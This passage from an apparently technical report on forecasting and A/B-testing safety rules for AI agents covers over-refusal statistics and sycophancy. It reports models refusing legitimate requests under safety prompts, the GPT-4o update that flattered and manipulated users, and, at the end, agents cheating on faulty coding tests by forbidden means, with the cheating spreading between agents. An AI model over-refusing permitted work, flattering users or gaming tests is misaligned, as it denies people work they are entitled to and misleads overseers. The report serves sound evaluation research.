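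An operator can't predict a model's over-refusal rate from its violation rate, or vice versa. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no relationship between the two across 72 models (a rank correlation of −0.10), as one would expect if models differ in how well they tell harmful instructions from legitimate ones as well as in how readily they refuse. Within two model families, however, models with fewer violations tended to refuse more legitimate instructions, with correlations of −0.89 among seven Claude models and −0.82 among seven Gemini models.

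### Thirteen models under 72 system prompts

The broadest evidence on which quantity a rule changes comes from Gupta and Tanwisuth. They used eight families of prompts, which state priorities such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family has three levels of clarity and three wordings at each level, for a total of 72 prompts. Ten open-weight models answered 600 unsafe and 250 safe requests under every prompt. Only outright refusals counted as refusals; asking a question or offering a safe alternative did not.

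This table gives the partial eta squared for each factor, which is the variation a factor explains divided by the sum of that variation and the variation nothing explains:

| Factor | Discriminability (d') | Refusal criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.914 | 0.942 |
| Prompt family | 0.080 | 0.286 |
| Clarity of wording | 0.014 | 0.188 |

Changing the prompt moved the criterion (c) far more than discriminability (d'). All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts about refusing (average c of 0.30) than under the prompts about answering directly (0.55). Clearer wording lowered the average c from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a default action lowered it to 0.36. Average d' stayed between 2.35 and 2.41, and those differences were not statistically significant.

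Discriminability (d') varied much more between models than between prompts. Among the ten open-weight models, it ranged from 0.98 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B to 3.02 for Gemma-4-31B. If both models started at the average criterion under vague wording and their criteria fell by the average amount, adding explicit conditions and a default action would raise over-refusal by 3.7 points in the DeepSeek model and 0.9 points in Gemma. Their real criteria are not average, so this calculation indicates only how much discriminability could matter.

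The study does not estimate how much the fall in c varied between models, which is its biggest gap for an operator making a forecast. Gupta and Tanwisuth's statistical model gives each AI model its own level but assumes the prompt has the same effect on all 13, so any interaction between model and prompt ends up in the unexplained variation. They report that 12 of the 13 moved in the same direction, but how far they moved could still have differed greatly.

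The results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are based on 28 to 30 requests each. When Gupta and Tanwisuth restricted all 13 models to the same 20 safe and 8 unsafe requests, the estimates for individual models changed, but the prompts still changed c more than d'. Twenty safe requests with three wordings give 60 answers per condition. With the correction the study used to avoid infinite values, one refusal instead of none among those 60 answers lowers d' by 0.43, about twice the gap between the average d' under the prompts about answering directly (2.46) and under those about evidence (2.25).

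Another weakness is the automated judge, a small Llama model that saw only the answers. One human rater checked 105 answers from the three proprietary models and agreed with the final automated label on 68.6%. Agreement was better on refusals, where the automated label matched 18 of the 21 the rater identified. But the judge also labelled as refusals 6 of the 27 answers in which the rater saw a safe alternative. A prompt that led an agent to offer more safe alternatives could therefore appear to make it refuse more.

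### Starting rates and room to improve

An agent that rarely breaks a rule has little to gain from it, as Claude's small gain in points on the GAP benchmark showed. How often an agent breaks a rule before being given it should therefore help predict how much the rule helps. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested one medical safety instruction on four models. The instruction told them to list the evidence present and missing, and to avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment when there was too little evidence. Each model answered 300 cases with and without the instruction, and an AI judge flagged overconfident answers. The last column comes from separate cases that contained enough information for a diagnosis.

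| Model | Overconfident without the instruction | Fall in points | Proportional fall | Change in correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.3% | 43.0 | 74% | −7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.7% | 30.0 | 37% | −58 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 19.3 | 42% | −2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0% | 6.3 | 53% | −10 points |

Ranking models by their starting rate correctly identifies Grok as the one with the least to gain, but wrongly puts Gemini ahead of Claude. The starting rate was a worse guide for ranking tasks. In cases with full information, 64.0% of answers were overconfident, and the instruction lowered that by only 6.7 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. In physicians' questions, almost all with clinical details removed, the starting rate was 47.0% and the fall was 31.3 points. The instruction covered what to do when information was missing, so it had the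 most effect on tasks where information was missing. An operator should check whether a rule's condition applies to a task before looking at the starting rate.

An operator could not have predicted the worst result in the study, Gemini's loss of correct diagnoses, from the first three columns. On cases with enough information, the overall share in which the models declined to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. Assuming that a rule lowers every agent's criterion equally, applying the same shift to Gemini's starting rate of 18% gives a forecast of about 55%, but the actual rate was 82%.

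Some of the differences between models come from the judge. When a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, scored the same answers, the average fall was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. The first judge rated answers as overconfident more often than the second did, by 54 points for Gemini but only 5 points for Grok. Two clinicians reviewed answers that only the first judge had flagged, and agreed with the second judge in all 46 cases they could assess. A forecast based on one judge's starting rates may therefore partly predict how that judge scores answers.

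### How a noisy starting rate creates a false pattern

Suppose 12 agents all have a true success rate of 60%, and a rule affects none of them. The operator measures each agent with 50 runs with the rule and 50 without it, so each measured rate has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/50) ≈ 6.9 points. An agent that happens to score 70% without the rule will score 60% with it on average, so the rule will seem to have lowered its score by 10 points. An agent that happens to score 50% without the rule will seem to gain 10 points. In a chart of the effects against the starting rates, the rule would appear to help weak agents and hurt strong ones.

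The size of the false correlation follows from the arithmetic. Let U1 be the measured rate without the rule and U2 the rate with it, both with variance σ² and no relationship between them. The measured effect is U2 − U1, which has variance 2σ². Its covariance with U1 is −σ², because U1 enters with a minus sign. The correlation is therefore

−σ²/(σ × √2σ) = −1/√2 ≈ −0.71

Correlations between a starting value and the later change in it have misled medical researchers. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, recall that many trials of blood pressure drugs found the largest falls in patients with the highest pressure, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analysis. In stroke research, *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* notes that if scores before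 and after are unrelated, researchers should compare the correlation between starting score and recovery with −0.71 instead of 0.

The bias is smaller when agents really do differ. Let k be the share of the variance in measured starting rates that comes from noise, and let b be the true slope, meaning the change in effect for each extra point of starting rate. A regression that uses the same runs for both gives, on average,

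b(1 − k) − k

If true starting rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and the noise is 6.9 points, then k = 48/148 ≈ 0.32. If a rule affects every agent equally, b = 0, but the regression gives −0.32. An agent measured at 10 points above the average would appear to lose about 3 points more than the others.

Separate baseline runs fix this. The operator does two sets of runs for each agent without the rule, uses the first set to measure the agent's starting rate and compares the second with the runs under the rule. Luck in the first set then no longer affects the measured effect. Noise in the starting rate still pulls the slope toward zero, so a true slope of b gives an expected slope of b(1 − k), where k is the noise variance, calculated as in the section on design, divided by the variance of the measured starting rates. If there is no true pattern, the expected slope is zero. If the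 true slope is −0.5, the regression gives about −0.34, and dividing by 1 − k recovers −0.5.

Chiolero and colleagues also tested a correction by the statistician Nils Blomqvist that needs no separate set of runs. It adds k to the slope from the shared runs and divides the result by 1 − k. In the example, this changes the slope from −0.66 to (−0.66 + 0.32)/0.68 = −0.5. In their simulations of children's body mass index, the correction was accurate when the researchers knew the amount of noise, but underestimating k left some of the false pattern in place. Separate runs are safer when k is uncertain, because an error in k then cannot produce a slope where none exists.

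Researchers who pool medical trials sometimes fit a line relating the rate of bad outcomes in treated patients to the rate in untreated patients across trials. A treatment with the same effect everywhere should give a slope of 1, but noise in the untreated rate flattens the line, so the treatment appears to work better where risk is high. *Measurement errors in control risk regression* (Guolo, 2021) compares several corrections. One of them, simulation-extrapolation, adds increasing amounts of noise to the data, records how the slope changes, and uses that trend to estimate the slope without noise. It performed satisfactorily in every scenario Guolo tried, and it makes no assumption about how the true untreated risks are distributed.

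### Legitimate work that looks forbidden

The same forecast works for types of task. If c falls by 0.3, over-refusal rises from 1% to 2.1% on a task that agents almost never refuse, and from 30% to 41% on one that they often refuse. Over-refusal should therefore rise by the most percentage points on legitimate tasks close to the forbidden area.

How often models refuse harmless requests depends on which requests are used. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), refusal rates for the models tested ranged from 0.4% to 2.8% on one set of harmless requests, XSTest, and from 15.2% to 45.2% on another, FalseReject. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) found that system prompts emphasising safety worsened over-refusal on three such sets. Refusal rates also depend on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) varied how strictly the prompt required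 an answer. When the task was to judge whether a text was offensive, models refused far more often if they were free not to answer, with rates as high as 74% for Llama-2-13B. The same changes made little or no difference when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

A request's closeness to a rule depends partly on single words. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained five versions of a model on the same 256 harmful requests, with answers that explained why each request was a problem. For each version, a statement of refusal was added to the roughly 51 answers whose requests contained a particular word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". On 250 harmless requests that looked harmful, each version complied less often when the request contained its own word and changed little otherwise. The experiment altered the models' training, so an instruction in a prompt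 may not have the same effect. But an operator can use the number of the rule's own words in a request as an easily computed predictor and compare it with a causal forest.

The refusal rate without the rule is a more direct measure of closeness, but estimating it takes many runs. If an agent refuses in none of 50 runs, its true refusal rate could still be nearly 6%. A fall of 0.3 in c would raise a 6% rate to more than 10%, and an operator who had seen no refusals would not have foreseen that loss.

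### Measurements inside the model

Operators that can inspect a model's internal activity may also be able to use it as a predictor. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 17 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. They ran 100 queries under 20 system prompts and measured how much each prompt changed the activity in each layer (a stage of the model's computation). They measured depth as the share of layers where similarity to the activity without a system prompt fell below 0.95, on a scale where 1 means the same structure. Models with deeper changes tended to give more varied answers across the prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.761.

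That correlation is about sensitivity to prompts in general, and only four of the 20 prompts concerned safety. In the 14 smaller models, safety prompts changed 7.3% of layers on average, compared with 4.9% for near-empty prompts and 50.3% for prompts that assigned a personality. The difference between safety prompts and near-empty ones was not significant. Telling a model "You have no restrictions" changed almost the same layers by the same amounts as telling it to be careful, so an operator cannot use the measure to predict whether refusals will rise or fall.

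Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply changing their computation. A simpler explanation is that their queries covered factual recall, reasoning and creative writing, where an instruction to refuse dangerous requests should change very little. The 17 models also aren't all independent cases, because six are different sizes of Qwen 2.5 and all six have depths of about 20% or less.

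Dherin and colleagues designed a measure for the safety instruction itself. It compares the internal activity just before the answer begins, with the instruction (A_safe) and without it (A_clean):

λ = (length of A_safe/length of A_clean) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two. When they point in nearly the same direction, a value near 1 means that the instruction has little influence on that request. The researchers searched for versions of the instruction with a high λ on harmful requests and a λ near 1 on harmless ones. Giving more weight to the harmless requests reduced over-refusal and let more attacks through, and some versions improved both rates on requests that the search had not used. The measure is therefore connected to behaviour within one model. The experiments adjusted the instruction for one small model at a time, so they leave open whether λ would predict which of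 several agents responds most.

Such forecasts have some precedent. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) used measurements taken beforehand to predict the side effects of directly amplifying single features inside a model, then checked the predictions on held-out features. On those features, the predictions worked for different outcomes in different models. An operator that reaches its models only through a company's interface can't use any of these methods, so its practical alternative is to do a few dozen trial runs with the rule.

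### Checking a forecast on agents and tasks it has not seen

A forecast can fit the tested agents perfectly and still predict the rule's effect on a new agent poorly. To check this, the operator removes every run of one agent, fits the forecast to the others, predicts the rule's effect on the removed agent, and compares the prediction with the measured effect. The operator repeats this for each agent.

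Removing an agent's own runs from the training data may not be enough to test predictions for a new agent. *EarlyEval* (2026), which predicts whether an agent will finish a task, notes that a held-out agent's model and software can each still appear in the training data as part of other agents. It therefore runs one test that excludes every agent with the same model and another that excludes every agent with the same software. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) uses five tests of increasing difficulty, including one that leaves out all agents with the same software and one that trains only on agents submitted before a given date. The date-based test matches the situation of an operator preparing for a new model.

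Task families need the same treatment. If one security audit stays in the training data, a forecast for other audits is not a forecast about a new kind of work. The right simple forecast to beat also depends on what is new, as *Agent psychometrics* (2026) recognises by using different averages for new tasks and new agents when it predicts success. For the effect of a rule, the equivalents are:

| What is new | What to leave out | Forecast to beat |
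|---|---|---|
| The agent | The agent and any others with its model | Average effect on each task family among the other agents |
| The kind of work | The whole task family | Each agent's average effect on the other families |
| Both | The agents and the family together | Average effect over everything that remains |

The operator should also compare every forecast with the simplest one, which predicts the average effect for every agent and task. *Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) includes a constant forecast of this kind when it predicts the success rates of 100 models, holding out one model at a time. Correlation is undefined for a constant forecast, so the comparison has to use the size of the errors.

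The four models that Afrasyab tested are too few to validate the procedure properly but enough to illustrate it. The third column shows each model's predicted fall in overconfident answers, which is the average fall in the other three. The fourth shows a second prediction, which is the model's own starting rate multiplied by the average proportional fall in the other three.

| Model left out | Measured fall | Average effect | Using the starting rate |
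|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 22.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 26.4 | 25.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 30.8 | 6.1 |
| Average error | | 15.8 | 9.7 |

Using the starting rate reduces the average error by more than a third, but nearly all of the improvement comes from Grok, and the forecast for Gemini gets worse. The starting rates also come from the same answers as the falls, so the two share noise, although this noise is small with 300 answers per model.

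A single score for a forecast is

skill = 1 − (its mean squared error/mean squared error of the average effect)

which is about 0.56 here. A score of 0 means that the predictors added nothing, and a negative score means that they did damage. Even a perfect forecast will score below 1, because the measured effects contain noise. If true effects have a standard deviation of 7 points and each measurement has a standard error of 7, the best possible score is about 0.5. With a standard error of 3, it is about 0.84. The operator should work out this limit before deciding that a forecast has failed.

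With few agents, one forecast can beat another by luck. If two forecasts were equally good, one or the other would still be closer to the measured effect for at least 9 of 12 agents about 15% of the time. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) left out each of six models in turn and found no reliable advantage from adding detailed measures of capability to a plain benchmark score. That study predicted success, which should be easier to predict than a rule's effect, because the effect is the difference between two success rates and has the noise of both.

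A few trial runs on the new agent can help more than another predictor. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts how much text an agent will generate during a task. For a new model, it combined data from other models with 3 to 10 trial tasks on the new one, and made smaller errors than a forecast trained on those trial tasks alone. An operator could estimate a rule's effect on a new agent in the same way, by shrinking the noisy trial result towards the forecast from older agents.

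### Why safe behaviour can fail to carry over to new tasks

Forecasts for new kinds of work are also harder to make if the safe way to do a task varies more between tasks than the ordinary way does. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the safe way often does vary more, and that better training on a limited set of tasks may not solve the problem.

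Their theory covers a simple control problem. The state x of a system changes at each step according to

next x = Ax + Bu + Dw

where u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance. The task is a matrix Q that sets how much each departure from the target costs, and a second matrix R sets the cost of acting. For every Q there is a best controller K(Q). The ordinary version minimises the expected cost when disturbances are random. The safe version minimises the cost under the worst disturbances within a fixed limit.

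The question is how quickly K(Q) changes as the task changes. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in the controller to the change in the task. When this constant is high, two similar tasks can need very different controllers, and a learner that has seen one may do badly on the other. Slutzky and colleagues prove that the constant for safe control is at least

α³/[‖A‖ × (2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖)]

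times the constant for ordinary control. The double bars measure the size of a matrix, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of A, B and R line up. In a system with one variable and B = R = 1, the factor is 1/(6|A|). If A = 0.01, safe control is at least 17 times as sensitive to the task. If A = 0.2, the factor is 0.83 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The proof also requires that the system settle quickly when left alone (in this example, |A| below about 0.26) and that the matrices be symmetric and give the same product when multiplied in either order. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for safe control even when these conditions did not hold.

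The experiments trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, then measured how far the agents' actions were from the teacher's. The units differ between the three settings.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids danger zones | 0.6 | 145 |
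| | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The last setting is the closest to an operator's work. Two versions of a small Llama model learned to imitate GPT-5.2 on tasks such as creating customer accounts. One version learned from a safe teacher, which also had to notice problems such as invalid email addresses and warn the user before saving personal information. The two versions copied their teachers about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the error rose by 57% for the version with the safe teacher and by 7% for the other.

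These results are only indirect evidence about a rule in a system prompt. The agents learned safety from demonstrations, while a large model given an instruction can draw on what it has already learned. The errors measure distance from the teacher's actions, not how often the agents did something dangerous. The theory also uses the Lipschitz constant as a proxy for the difficulty of learning. The experiments still give an operator a reason to distrust a safety forecast that has proved accurate only on familiar tasks. A rule that told agents to warn users about invalid addresses might work well on account creation and fail on refunds, where the warning signs are different. An operator can check for this by leaving refunds out of the data when testing the forecast, then running the rule on a sample of refunds before customers depend on it.

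## Testing a rule on live traffic and among interacting agents

The operator has to try the rule on live traffic to learn whether a customer who is refused will rephrase the request, give up or cancel the contract, because tests on prepared tasks can't show this. In a staged A/B test, the operator applies the rule to a small random share of the traffic, such as 1%, and compares it with an equally large share without the rule. The operator increases the share to 10% and then 50% only if no important measure has got worse.

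The operator also has to choose what to randomise:

| Unit | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A classifier that judges each request alone | A refused user can resend the request and land in the other arm |
| Session | An instruction that stays in the agent's context | A refused user can open a new session |
| User | Any rule that may change whether people come back | Colleagues share files and agents |
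| Organisation | Agents that work together | There are far fewer organisations than users |

Suppose a test applies the rule to a random half of all requests, and the rule always blocks a certain legitimate request. A user who resends it has an even chance of success on the second attempt. After full rollout every attempt would fail, so the test understates the harm to users. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes the user as a common unit for web experiments, and randomizing by user is a sensible default for a safety rule if agents do not interact.

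### Metrics that can block a launch

Most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for each experiment. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) sorts them by purpose. Data-quality metrics show whether the test ran properly, success metrics show whether the change achieved its aim, and guardrail metrics track things the change must not seriously worsen, such as page loading time. The remaining metrics help explain the result. For a safety rule, the rate of violations would be the success metric. The guardrails would include legitimate jobs completed, both overall and in each kind of work the operator expects the rule to harm.

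Counting the users in each arm is a useful data-quality check. If the operator split users evenly but finds 50,000 without the rule and 49,000 with it, chance would produce a gap this large less than 0.2% of the time. Something, perhaps a logging fault, has probably removed users from one arm, and the comparison is no longer fair.

A guardrail metric that shows no significant change may be too noisy to reveal one. In a test on Microsoft's MSN homepage, page views per user rose by 0.5%, which the business would have considered meaningful, but the test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. Each guardrail therefore needs an equivalence test, as described in the section on design.

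Another problem is that checking the results every day makes false alarms more likely. If the rule has no effect, ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. The operator still has to watch the results, because it may need to stop a harmful test quickly. A reasonable compromise is to let an early warning stop the rollout, but to approve the next stage only on the planned date.

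### What the GPT-4o tests missed

These checks protect only against harms that somebody measures. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. The A/B test tracked aggregate measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. Some expert testers had reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well.

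The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its launch checks. It had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, so the A/B test partly measured the kind of approval that training had rewarded.

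The tests failed to measure the harm, which is a different problem from overlooking a subgroup. Ratings broken down by country or type of user might still have shown approval in every group, because people often like answers that agree with them. OpenAI published no results by group, so its account can't show whether the update harmed some users more than others. It does show that average results can be favourable even when a change causes harm that none of the metrics measures. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception and unreliability, even when the A/B results look good.

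### Watching segments during the test

An average can mislead even when the right metrics exist. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that was meant to raise revenue without changing the number of advertisements. Advertisements per page fell by 0.6% overall. They fell by 2.3% on pages users returned to with the back button, but rose by 0.3% on pages users saw for the first time. Microsoft cared more about the first-time pages and concluded that the change had missed its goal.

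A rule can change who belongs to a segment, which causes the problem described in the section on outcomes. In another Bing test, visits per user rose both among people who saw a certain kind of extra link and among people who didn't, but the overall average stayed the same. The new ranking showed the links to fewer people. Those who stopped seeing them were less active than the rest of their old group but more active than their new one, so both groups' averages rose. Comparing the number of users in each segment between the two arms will often reveal such a shift.

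A segment's membership can also change on its own. Yun and colleagues check how much it shifts over time before they let Meta's ranking system treat the segment differently. An operator that plans to exempt "new customers" from a rule should do the same, since that group will soon contain different customers.

### Finding a large loss in a small share of sessions

Suppose a classifier flags 2% of sessions and lowers the success rate in those sessions from 80% to 50%. Nothing changes in the other 98%, so the average moves by

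0.02 × (−30) = −0.6 percentage points

The operator would need about 140,000 sessions for an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. The unaffected sessions add noise but no information about the effect, a problem called dilution.

The remedy is to run the classifier in both arms but let it act in only one. In the control arm, the system just records which sessions the classifier would have flagged. The operator then compares the flagged sessions between the two arms. Detecting a fall from 80% to 50% takes about 72 flagged sessions, which would come from about 3,600 sessions in total. An operator with 100,000 sessions a day could collect that many in two days with 1% of its traffic in each arm.

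Web companies call this triggered analysis. *Zero to Hero* (Deng, Kanai and colleagues, 2021) explains that multiplying the effect among triggered users by the share who trigger gives the overall effect, here −30 × 0.02 = −0.6. When 5% of users trigger, this estimate has roughly a twentieth of the variance of a plain comparison of all users.

The comparison is fair only if the rule has not yet affected which sessions count as flagged. A user who is refused may rephrase the request and set off the classifier again, so the operator should select sessions by their first flag and then count everything that follows. The operator can easily check that the share of flagged sessions is about the same in both arms and that unflagged sessions have the same success rate in both.

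The harm may also appear later. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) favours triggering by user instead of by session, because a change can affect what people do on days when they don't encounter it. Once a user has triggered, the analyst includes all of that user's activity in the analysis period. The analysis would therefore still include a customer who stops sending security work after one refusal.

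The flagged sessions may not represent the operator's customers. *Addressing Hidden Imperfections in Online Experimentation* (2022) gives an example with one user in group A for every two in group B. If 10% of group A and 50% of group B trigger, the ratio among triggered users becomes 1 to 10. To get the average effect across its ordinary mix of customers, an operator has to estimate the effect for each group and reweight the results.

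#### When nobody logged the control arm

Sometimes the operator knows which sessions the classifier flagged in the arm with the rule, but has no such record for the control arm. Deng and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It relies on the rule having no effect on unflagged sessions.

The analyst first uses the arm with the rule to train a model that predicts whether a session gets a flag. The analyst then gives each control session a weight equal to its predicted chance of not being flagged, so that the weighted control arm resembles the unflagged sessions in the other arm. Call the difference in success between these two sets D0. Since the rule affected neither set, D0 should be zero apart from noise. If D is the plain difference between the whole arms, the improved estimate is

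D − θ × D0, where θ = Cov(D, D0)/Var(D0)

Most of the noise in D comes from unflagged sessions and also appears in D0, so the subtraction removes much of it. In one real experiment, the method reduced the variance by a factor of 60. The method can introduce bias if the weights don't make the two sets comparable, and a D0 far from zero suggests this problem.

An instruction in the system prompt has no trigger, because the agent reads it in every session. The operator can still label requests in both arms as close to the rule or far from it and analyse the close ones separately, but can't assume that the instruction has no effect on the far ones.

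### Users who leave or try again

Refusals change how much people use an agent, which can distort later measurements. Suppose ten customers each want one job done. Without the rule, they send ten requests and all succeed. With the rule, five customers succeed on the first try, while the other five are refused, rephrase and then succeed. The success rate per request falls from 100% to 67%, although every customer got the job done. Usage also rises by half, from 10 requests to 15, which an analyst might mistake for growth.

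Kohavi and colleagues describe a similar case at Bing, where a bug gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% because people had to search again, and revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements had become relatively more useful. They recommend measuring sessions per user instead, since satisfied people come back more often.

The callers may be AI agents, which differ in how they respond. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, removed the answers to several hundred questions from a search index and had the search tool reply that it had found nothing reliable. On one set of questions, Qwen3-8B went from 1.4 searches per question to 4.1, but on another it stayed at about 1.2. On that second set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 2.2 to 4.3, while Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 2.3. A rule that blocks tool calls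 could therefore double the traffic from one agent and leave another's unchanged. When the message also suggested trying a different query or answering "unknown", Qwen3-8B made 1.7 searches per question on the first set instead of 4.1.

Customers who leave cause the opposite error. Take the invented operator from the first section, with 900 routine tasks at 85% success under the rule and 100 audits at 50%, for an average of 81.5%. If customers withdraw 80 of the 100 audits the following month, the average becomes

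(900 × 85% + 20 × 50%)/920 ≈ 84.2%

The service seems to have improved because its unhappiest customers have left. The operator can avoid this bias by tracking everyone it originally assigned to each arm and treating departure as an outcome.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the style of refusal may affect how many people leave. In the study, 480 participants rated 3,840 chatbot responses for frustration, willingness to use the system again and other reactions. Vague, general answers reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The participants were acting out assigned scenarios, so the study measured their stated willingness to use the system again, not whether anyone left.

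Filters for suspicious accounts can also remove real users from the data. When MSN added slides to its homepage, some people clicked so much more that a filter removed them as bots, which made a successful change look like a failure. A user who keeps rephrasing a refused request could look like an attacker and be removed too. Users who remember a refusal can also affect the results of the next experiment, so the operator should randomly reassign users before starting it.

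### Measures that respond to unequal effects

An operator who doesn't know which groups to check can still look for signs that a rule has made results more uneven. One way is to compare percentiles instead of averages. A quantile effect is the difference between the arms at the same percentile, for instance the 5th percentile with the rule minus the 5th percentile without it.

Comparing percentiles requires an outcome with more than two values, such as each customer's success rate. Suppose every customer starts at 80%, and the rule moves nine-tenths of them to 85% and the rest to 50%. The mean rises by 1.5 percentage points and the median by 5, but the 5th percentile falls by 30.

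Real success rates are noisier than this. If every customer has a true rate of 80% and orders only ten jobs, the 5th percentile will be about 60% by chance alone. This noise affects both arms, so only the difference between them is informative. Dmitriev and colleagues also warn that percentiles are often less sensitive to changes than averages.

#### LinkedIn's inequality index

LinkedIn uses a measure that economists developed to compare incomes. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, calculate the Atkinson index of an outcome such as visits per member in each arm of an A/B test. For n members with outcomes x, it is

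A = 1 − [(sum of x^(1−ε))/n]^(1/(1−ε))/(mean of x)

The index is zero if everyone has the same outcome and rises with inequality. The parameter ε, which must not equal 1 in this formula, measures how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. LinkedIn suggests setting ε by asking people what trade-offs they would make. For example, if half of the members account for 95% of a million weekly visits, a manager could be asked how many visits they would give up to reduce that share to 70%.

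Multiplying the mean by 1 − A gives the outcome that, if everyone had it, the decision-maker would consider as good as the actual unequal outcomes. In the example with customers at 85% and 50%, the mean is 81.5%. With ε = 0.5, the equivalent is about 81.1%, above the 80% that every customer had originally. With ε = 2, it is about 79.4%, below the original 80%. Whether the rule counts as an improvement therefore depends on ε, so the operator should choose ε before seeing the results.

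LinkedIn applied the method to thousands of experiments over more than a year. Each month a team picked the experiments with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and met the people who ran them. Many changes with no average effect still affected some members. One attempt to promote a feature did not harm the rest of the site on average but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections tended to reduce inequality. Often the engineers had not intended the effect.

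The measured effect on inequality also depends on which members the test includes. A change tested only on fairly active members might reduce inequality within the test by helping the less active among them, but widen the gap between them and the inactive members left out. Saint-Jacques and colleagues therefore also estimate the index for the whole site.

The index has a serious flaw for judging safety rules, because inequality can fall when a rule only makes results worse. This would happen if a rule cut the success rate of audits from 95% to the 80% that everyone else gets. Percentiles and the index also both ignore which customers have which success rates. If a rule swapped the success rates of two halves of the customers, leaving one half worse off and the other better off, neither measure would change. Both are useful as warnings, but only group effects can show who lost.

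### When one agent's rule affects another

As the first section noted, a rule can affect agents that don't have it if agents share files or pass work to each other. In this invented case, an operator runs a network of agents and measures how often they violate policy:

| Agents with the rule | Violations by agents without it | Violations by agents with it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | – |
| Half | 12% | 8% |
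| All | – | 6% |

A test within the mixed network compares violation rates of 12% for agents without the rule and 8% for agents with it, a difference of 4 percentage points. Full rollout lowers the rate from 20% to 6%, a drop of 14 points. The test misses most of the benefit because the agents without the rule have improved too, perhaps because they see fewer violations to copy. This effect is called spillover.

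Guo and colleagues write a unit's outcome as the sum of its starting level, the effect of its own treatment and the effect of other units' treatments. Here an agent's own rule lowers its violations by 4 points. The other agents' rules lower them by 8 points when half have the rule and by 10 when all do, so giving every agent the rule lowers an agent's violations by 4 + 10 = 14 points.

Spillover can also make a rule look better than it is. Suppose half the agents in a network have the rule and hand their risky jobs to the half without it. The violation rate might then be 10% among agents with the rule and 26% among the others, a gap of 16 points. Once every agent has the rule, those jobs can no longer be handed to agents without it, and the violation rate might be 18%, only 2 points below the 20% seen before the rule was introduced.

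The operator can avoid this problem by randomising whole teams or networks, so that all the agents that influence each other are in the same arm. Giving the rule to no agents in some teams, half in others and all in the rest would fill in the whole table. Randomising teams gives less precise estimates than randomising individual agents, because of the clustering described in the section on design.

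Silent triggering also needs more care among interacting agents. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) requires that no unit's assignment affect which units trigger or the outcomes of units that do not trigger. Many of the paper's experiments showed no sign that one unit's treatment affected whether another triggered, but agents that copy each other's requests could easily violate both conditions.

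### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides strong evidence that agents influence each other's compliance. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. Their instructions prohibited tampering with the tests or writing code for specific test inputs, and required them to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass by forbidden means. The 17 preregistered experiments included 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it played. Most used one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

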